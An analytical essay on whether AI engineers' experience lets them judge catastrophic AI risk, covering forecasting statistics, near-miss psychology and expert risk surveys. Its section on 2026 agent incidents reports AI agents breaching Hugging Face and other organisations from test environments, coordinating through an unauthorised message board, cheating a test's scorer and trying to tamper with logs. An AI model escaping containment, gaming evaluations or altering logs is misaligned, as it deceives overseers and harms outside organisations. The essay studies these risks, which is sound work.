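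A good record on other forecasts doesn't show that someone can accurately judge the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who give the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If the true chance of some event is 0.1%, that forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.010 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, so luck hides the difference in their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence using the Brier score, and about a hundred million with another common scoring method.

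Those enormous numbers depend on mixing a few rare events with many common ones. Suppose the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 similar, independent events, and none happened. If the 1% figure were right, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred comparable cases can therefore expose a serious overestimate of a rare risk. There are no such cases for AI extinction, so the argument depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

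They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, she argues that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful, including for policy. The Effective Altruism Forum's automatically generated summary of the piece lists several reasons. A number is clearer than a phrase such as "a real possibility", and changes in it over time show how a forecaster responds to new evidence. Forecasting can also help policymakers identify the main uncertainties.

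These are good reasons to ask engineers for numbers, but they don't show that the numbers are accurate. A precise figure may hide how little evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a probability to a unique event, so the dispute is mainly about how much a government may do based on such a probability.

A second reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a more serious objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet they claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify the restriction. A person can accept that principle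 about the use of state power without believing that the risk is small.

### Gradual catastrophes and misuse

Among possible catastrophes, a sudden loss of control differs most from a training run, because people might see no comparable outcome until it was too late. Other catastrophes could give them more to learn from.

In a gradual loss of control, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems. People can observe the results of each step, such as whether staff still catch the system's mistakes and whether an office can go back to working without it. Someone who had watched many such handovers might learn to recognise when people had stopped supervising a system properly.

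The feedback could still mislead. If a system works well, its users see good results and give it more authority, while the people who used to do the work lose their skills or leave. Each month's results may support handing over more authority, even as the earlier handovers become harder to reverse. The users would find out how much control they had lost only when they tried to take it back.

Misuse has a longer history. Criminals attacked computer systems before they had AI, and states built biological weapons. Past attacks are at least a rough reference class for what attackers want and how often they fail. Security specialists or experts on disease often have the most practice judging these risks. An AI engineer may be able to judge from experience how much a model helps someone write malicious code, but that experience may be poor evidence of whether an attacker could use the code to shut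 down a country's electricity supply.

It's also harder to estimate the frequency of very large attacks from small ones than it is for asteroids. Suppose that attacks with ten times as many victims are ten times rarer, and that the largest on record had 1,000 victims. An attack with a billion victims is six tenfold steps larger, so it would be a million (10⁶) times rarer than the largest on record. But if each step made attacks only five times rarer, the billion-victim attack would be only 15,625 (5⁶) times rarer, making it 64 times as likely as the first estimate implied. Physics keeps the pattern for asteroids stable, but a new AI model could change the pattern for attacks as soon as attackers got access to it, and defenders would change it again by responding to each attack.

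## What can engineers learn from the absence of catastrophe so far?

Many AI engineers have helped release a model, and none of these releases has led to a catastrophe. This record is the only feedback on catastrophe that engineers have had. It is strong evidence against very high risks but weak evidence against the lower ones that people argue about.

### What ten clean releases rule out

Suppose an engineer has worked on ten releases, all of them clean, meaning that none caused a catastrophe. If every release carries the same risk p, and the releases are independent of one another, the chance of ten clean ones is (1 − p)¹⁰. With p at 26%, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians therefore say that ten clean releases give a 95% upper bound of 26% per release, because any higher risk would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. For n clean releases, the bound is:

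p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean releases | 95% upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The true risk may be far below the bound, or zero. But ten releases without a catastrophe rule out only a risk above about one in four per release, and hardly anyone in the dispute thinks the releases so far were that risky.

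A company could get a longer record by counting conversations instead of releases, but the lower bound on risk per conversation wouldn't make the future any safer. A billion conversations without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about 3 in a billion per conversation. At that level of risk, there would still be a 95% chance of a catastrophe in the next billion conversations.

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean record should move someone who is undecided. Suppose an engineer thinks that the risk per release is either 5% or 0.1%, and considers the two equally likely. After ten clean releases, the probability of the higher figure is:

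0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.999¹⁰) = 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.990) ≈ 0.38

Her estimate of the risk from the next release falls from about 2.6% to 1.9%. She would need 59 clean releases before the probability of the higher figure fell below 5%.

The same record does little to settle a disagreement. A colleague who started out 90% sure of the higher figure would still be 84% sure after ten clean releases, and one who started at 10% would drop to 6%. If the two possible figures were 1% and 0.1%, an engineer who started at 50% would drop only to 48%.

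### Rising capability and shared safeguards

These calculations assume that all ten releases carried the same risk. But each new model can usually do more than the last, and a model that can't carry out a long plan without help gives little information about one that can.

Suppose the first release has a 0.01% risk of causing a catastrophe and the risk doubles with each release. There is then about a 90% chance of getting through the first ten releases without a catastrophe, but the eleventh would have a 10% risk. An engineer could learn almost nothing about that risk from the first ten releases. If safeguards improve faster than capabilities, the risk falls instead, and the past record makes the next release look more dangerous than it is.

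Releases aren't independent either. A company may use the same monitoring software and the same kind of safety training for all its models. If these work only because no model has yet tried hard to get around them, ten clean releases are closer to one test than to ten. The outcomes may also be incomplete, since a model that went on sale last month counts as clean today even though its customers are still finding new uses for it.

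### Records that only survivors can keep

If a release had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. So every record we can consult contains no human extinction, whether the risk was high or low. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that it leads people to underestimate the risk of such events, and called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

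Suppose there are 1,000 worlds where each release has a 5% risk of extinction and 1,000 where the risk is 0.1%. After ten releases, people survive in about 599 of the first group and 990 of the second. An engineer who knows only that she lives in one of the surviving worlds might reason that 599 of the 1,589 are high-risk, so the chance that hers is high-risk is 38%, which matches the earlier calculation. She might instead reason that anyone able to ask the question will find a clean record in either kind of world, so the record isn't evidence about the risk and she should stay at 50%. The philosopher Teruji Thomas defends the first approach, ordinary updating, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

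Whoever is right, observer selection can only weaken the reassurance that the ordinary calculation draws from a clean record, or leave it unchanged. It applies only to catastrophes with no survivors. If a release had killed a tenth of humanity, the rest would have noticed, so the absence of such an event is ordinary evidence.

### How people learn about rare events

Engineers may form an intuition about how dangerous releases are without doing any of these calculations. Psychologists have found that people who learn odds from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds tend to do the opposite. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Israel.

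The experiment used six choices between two options, and each student made three of them. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before picking one to play for real money.

One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took it, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in how often they chose the option with the better average payoff.

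Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event with a probability of 10%. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also had more influence, and a rare event is seldom among the most recent. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

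Researchers have disagreed about whether small samples fully explain the gap. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error in 2006, but argues that sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a gap remained when sampling error was almost absent.

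Small samples alone could lead AI engineers to underestimate catastrophic risk. If each release had a 5% risk of catastrophe, about 60% of engineers with ten releases in their careers would never see one. Those engineers might sincerely feel that releases are safe.

Outsiders may instead give AI catastrophe too much weight because they know it only from descriptions. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read this figure and worry, while few doctors have ever seen a case, so the two may disagree even though they have the same statistics. We can tell who gives the seizures too much or too little weight because the true rate is known. Nobody knows the true rate for AI catastrophe, so the experiments can explain why engineers and outsiders might feel differently about it but can't show which group is closer to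 the truth. Engineers also read vivid accounts of AI catastrophe, which may lead them to give the risk more weight.

### Near misses as reassurance or warning

Engineers might learn more from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have found that people often treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly.

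Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change what people do next. They described one experiment in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, written with Peter Madsen. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving when a severe sandstorm was very likely. They all learned that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had driven through storms before without damage. About three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

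Some of this could be sensible. If each storm has a 40% chance of wrecking a rover, the rover has only a 22% chance of surviving three, so a run of survivals is a reason to suspect that 40% is too high. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An engineer could likewise keep saying that the risk of catastrophe is 5% while becoming more willing to release models after each narrow escape. This change wouldn't show up in a survey that recorded only her probability estimate.

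People can also read a near miss as a warning. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes or that it was lucky. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls these the resilient and vulnerable interpretations. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) describes an experiment in which people who heard about an earlier near miss that did no damage took fewer precautions against a hurricane than people who heard nothing about the past. They also took fewer than people who heard about a near miss with obvious bad effects. Hearing about the harmless near miss made them more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks.

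Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this. An article published by AIHA, an association for workplace health and safety specialists, claims that safety professionals are nearly alone in seeing near misses as warnings before anything goes wrong. But according to a Newswise press release about a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, experts in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less flood insurance after a near miss, as members of the public did. All these experiments used short scenarios about storms, floods or spacecraft, so they show a common human tendency but don't measure its strength in AI engineers.

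Temperament and management also affect whether people recognise near misses as warnings. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used a sample of 298 people to build a questionnaire about near misses, and found that some people are generally more inclined than others to see them as warnings. Two equally skilled engineers may therefore draw opposite lessons from the same event. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA in which staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. A company may record few near misses because its systems are safe or because its managers don't encourage people to look for them.

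### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the incident was more than a near miss. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards, and the main cause was a research model that the company used only internally. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

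The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had earlier emphasised a search for solutions to the test.

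Anthropic disclosed similar failures later that month. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

These events contradicted some specific expectations. Engineers at both companies had relied on test environments to keep agents away from outside systems. OpenAI's agents also coordinated on a large scale even though each ran in its own sandbox, so engineers can no longer assume that separate sandboxes keep agents from working together. Staff also did not catch the problem early. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

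Engineers received clear feedback on containment within months. A count of clean releases would have missed this feedback, because the incidents happened in testing and the main model at OpenAI had never been released. A perfect release record can therefore omit the most dangerous thing a company's models have done.

Engineers can read the Hugging Face incident in both ways Dillon describes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. These points support LeCun's view that badly designed sandboxes were to blame. But according to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself called the incident a failure of alignment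 as much as of security, and a better sandbox fixes only the security failure. OpenAI can run its guardrails on recorded activity to see whether they would have raised an alarm, but that wouldn't show what the agents would have done if the guardrails had blocked them.

Whether the incident was a near miss for something much worse depends on what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent in such an incident would have been willing to go further, and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their review left out the weeks in May when the behaviour first appeared.

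How much the break-in should change an engineer's estimate of catastrophic risk also depends on how much she thinks unreliable containment adds to that risk. Suppose she thought containment at AI companies was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a break-in like this had a 1% chance of happening within a year if it was reliable and a 30% chance if it was not. After the break-in, she should be about 97% sure that containment is unreliable. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% with reliable containment and 2% without it, her overall estimate rises from 1.5% to just under 2%. If she puts it at 1% and 20%, her estimate rises from 10.5% to about 19%. The break-in is good evidence about containment, but she still has to choose between those two pairs of numbers by argument, because nobody has ever seen an escape from a sandbox lead to mass death.

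## Do practitioners' risk estimates show the marks of skill?

When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Nobody can score that estimate yet, though analysts have scored the 2016 survey's forecasts of narrow milestones. Even without a score, skilled judges can usually be recognised because they give about the same answer when someone rewords a question and tend to agree with colleagues who have had the same practice. If skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, the people who do best on questions with known answers should also tend to agree with one another on the open ones.

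Estimates that lack these marks are unlikely to come from skill, but the marks do not guarantee accuracy, just as an expert in the lens model can be very consistent and still be wrong.

### Different wordings, different answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. AI Impacts gave random groups different wordings of questions, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

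Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to outperform workers in the same way in every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates are 69 years apart.

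A smaller change of format also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. On the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations question came after estimates for particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. These differences may explain part of the gap, but someone with a firm sense of where AI is heading shouldn't change their forecast by decades because of them.

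The dates affect estimates of catastrophe too. A researcher who expects machines to do every task by 2047 has to consider the risk from them over the 53 years to 2100. One who expects full automation in 2116 could reasonably give a much lower risk for this century, because such machines would arrive after it ends.

The extinction estimates were steadier. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* covers four wordings of the question. Three had a median of 5%, and the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%.

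The narrower question should have received the lower answer, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. It may have received the higher one because naming a specific cause makes extinction easier to imagine. The doubling also exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the wordings, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%.

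The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, found a much larger wording effect when it asked college graduates about the risk of extinction. Those who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Among those who saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in how many", the typical estimate was less than one in a million. We can't infer from members of the public how far AI researchers' estimates would move, but the result is a reason to try the second format with researchers, since the surveys by AI Impacts asked for percentages.

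AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, describes a sample of 1,580 researchers. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The gap between tasks and occupations remained, with forecasts giving a 50% chance of automation by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. The gap has recurred across surveys, so it isn't random noise, and the wording seems to push people's answers in a predictable direction.

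Stable estimates can also be a sign that people have little to go on. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked about the argument that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research. The median answer both times was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly right, although ChatGPT had come out in between. The unchanged answer may reflect a settled view, but people also tend to say fifty-fifty when they have no idea.

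Answers can look more contradictory than they are if readers ignore the definitions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment. The word "catastrophe" is even easier to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, that meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation, so a cyberattack could qualify through financial losses alone.

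### What agreement can prove

Estimators can easily agree without having any skill. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The paper warns that these are "not independent judgments", because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert surveys. People who read the same essays and spend time together can agree for similar reasons.

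A simple formula shows how much shared error matters. If N people make equally large errors, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size (N_eff) is about 2. A survey of all 1,000 would measure the group's opinion very precisely but provide little more information about the risk than two independent estimates.

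AI researchers don't agree closely about the risk of extinction. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three extinction questions in its latest survey, 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, while 26% gave at least 25%. Many researchers may not realise how divided the field is. In the 2023 survey, 671 people said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, and only 10% answered "a lot" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). The same survey found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the rest. Where someone studied isn't an obvious source of insight into AI, so the expectations of people around them may have shaped these forecasts too.

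For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind such disagreements. He found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The table gives each group's average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

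| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Nearly all the safety researchers agreed about the off switch, but there were only ten of them, and most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field. People apply to such a programme because they already take the danger seriously, and then spend months discussing it with one another. The 18 respondents from industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

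Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 33% said the same of the AI alignment problem. Familiarity with these ideas was lowest among the people who were least concerned.

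Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, and some sceptics may have rejected arguments they had never heard. But people who worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the concern may have come first. Someone who knows the term has come across an argument, good or bad, but that gives them no practice at judging when AI systems become dangerous. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning methods.

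### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, to test whether people who disagreed about such risks could change one another's minds. The 169 participants included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate answers to short-range questions.

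The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, their median estimates were 12% and about 2%, respectively.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams where the two groups had to address each other's arguments. They could win money, partly by predicting other participants' forecasts well. After months of discussion, the two groups' forecasts about AI had barely converged.

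If the experts' higher estimates had come from facts they could lay out, months of discussion should have persuaded at least some of the superforecasters to raise theirs. Tacit knowledge might not come through in a written argument, so the experts' failure to persuade doesn't prove they had none. But the superforecasters could also appeal to a feel for probabilities that they couldn't fully explain, and the discussion gave neither side a way to test the other's intuition.

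### Near-term accuracy and long-term estimates

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. These questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

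AI progress surprised both groups, and surprised the superforecasters more. The figures below are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
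| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four rows reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Their combined weight is therefore probably nearer to that of a single row, which favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

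The climate questions give another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may have had an enthusiasm for their own field that is common among experts and been lucky that the field advanced quickly.

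The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-range forecasts with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results don't show that more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried about AI.

A real link could still have escaped notice. A score on a few dozen questions contains a lot of luck, and luck weakens any correlation:

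r_observed = r_true × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If it was 0.25, and the true correlation between skill and worry about AI was 0.3, the expected observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations nearly that large, so a true correlation of 0.3 would be easy to miss. The results are harder to reconcile with a strong link.

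Forecasters can also score well on short-range questions by predicting that nothing will change, which may be the wrong habit for judging catastrophes. Individual forecasters failed to beat this simple rule, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who applied the rule to AI catastrophe would be right every year until one occurred. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it can't remove errors that forecasters share.

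More recent forecasts suggest that the two groups' disagreement about risk involves more than how fast AI will progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Their forecasts of the task length AI would reach by the end of 2026 were almost identical, at 3.4 and 3.5 hours.

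The superforecasters on this panel were still less worried than the experts. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives their median estimate of the chance that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 as 2.4%, compared with 5% for the experts. The gap was much smaller than in 2022, but different people took part, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they were told to assume rapid progress.

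### Twenty per cent against 0.12%

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the deepest disagreement through an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between 22 people with opposing views. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all experts, gave a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between two typical researchers.

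The two groups can't both be close to the truth, because the larger estimate is about 167 times the smaller one. If the true risk were their geometric mean, √(20 × 0.12), or about 1.5%, each group would be wrong by a factor of 13. Any other value would make one group's error larger. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates were 3% and 0.38%, so at least one group was wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more.

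Two people with different information can reasonably give different probabilities, but that explains little of the disagreement that remained here. These participants spent weeks exchanging their evidence and arguments, and neither side moved much. They still differed mostly in how they weighed the same material.

Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. The sceptics put the probability of no such catastrophe by 2100 at 99.88%, and the concerned group put it at 80%. If none has happened by then, that evidence will favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1.

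The two groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. They expected one of the best to close about 5% of the gap between their estimates. They were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which included major population decline and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of one of these outcomes, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such harm and how extreme it would be.

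### Few of these people were engineers at leading laboratories

These studies measure the judgment of practitioners, superforecasters and policy specialists far better than they measure the judgment of AI engineers.

| Study | Participants | Engineers at leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | Number unclear, since publications determined who was invited |
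| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | Probably under-represented, according to the survey's organisers |
| Field | 111 | At most 18, the number of engineers and researchers from all of industry |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | A minority at most, since 89 were superforecasters and many of the 80 experts worked on other risks |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 | Few at most, since only 11 were in the concerned group and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters |
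| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | Number unclear, since people in policy and governance also qualified |

According to Portfolio, the December 2024 survey sampled people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. Leading AI companies have been publishing less in those venues, so the engineers whose experience people cite most often in the public dispute are among the hardest for this kind of survey to reach.

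*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three risk estimates that current and former laboratory researchers have given in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

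These numbers may be closer than they look. If Williams thought there was an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 0.2 × 70%, or 14%. If he thought neither was likely, it would be close to 70%. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether he and Hubinger agree.

People who volunteer an estimate also differ from those who don't. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment between 40% and 60%, on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom speak openly of extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý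 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. An engineer at the same companies who thinks the risk is negligible would have had less reason to agree to an interview.

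## Can technical skill carry over to judgments of catastrophe?

In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, a rocket company, tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They feared that the below-freezing temperatures forecast for launch time would make the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded the next day, killing its crew of seven. Price (2023) uses the case in *Big Bang, Low Bar* to argue that institutions should listen when technical experts warn of disaster. He adds that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

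No shuttle had exploded before, so the Thiokol engineers had no practice at predicting that outcome. Their skill carried over because the danger came from a part they had designed, in conditions they could specify. Price accepts that experts are less directly connected to the danger in the case of AI, since AGI, unlike the shuttle, was not about to launch the next day. An AI engineer can claim the same authority only where her knowledge bears on a catastrophe as directly as the Thiokol engineers' knowledge did.

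### What engineers know about today's models

An engineer who has read thousands of transcripts may notice that a new model is behaving strangely before any benchmark shows it. She can often check whether she was right, so her colleagues have good reason to listen when she says something is wrong. They have less reason to trust her sense of how much harm the model could do, because she has never seen strange behaviour end in catastrophe. If she notices nothing odd, that is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since people may have worked for two years with models susceptible to emergent misalignment without noticing it.

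Engineers also know how poorly anyone understands these systems. Someone who has watched a small set of training examples change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways can testify to that without having seen a disaster. Such testimony is good evidence against a company's claim that it fully controls what its models do, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. If engineers can't predict how a model will behave after training, they also can't be sure that it will seek power or turn against people. Their testimony therefore justifies a wider range of estimates and removes one reason for a very low estimate.

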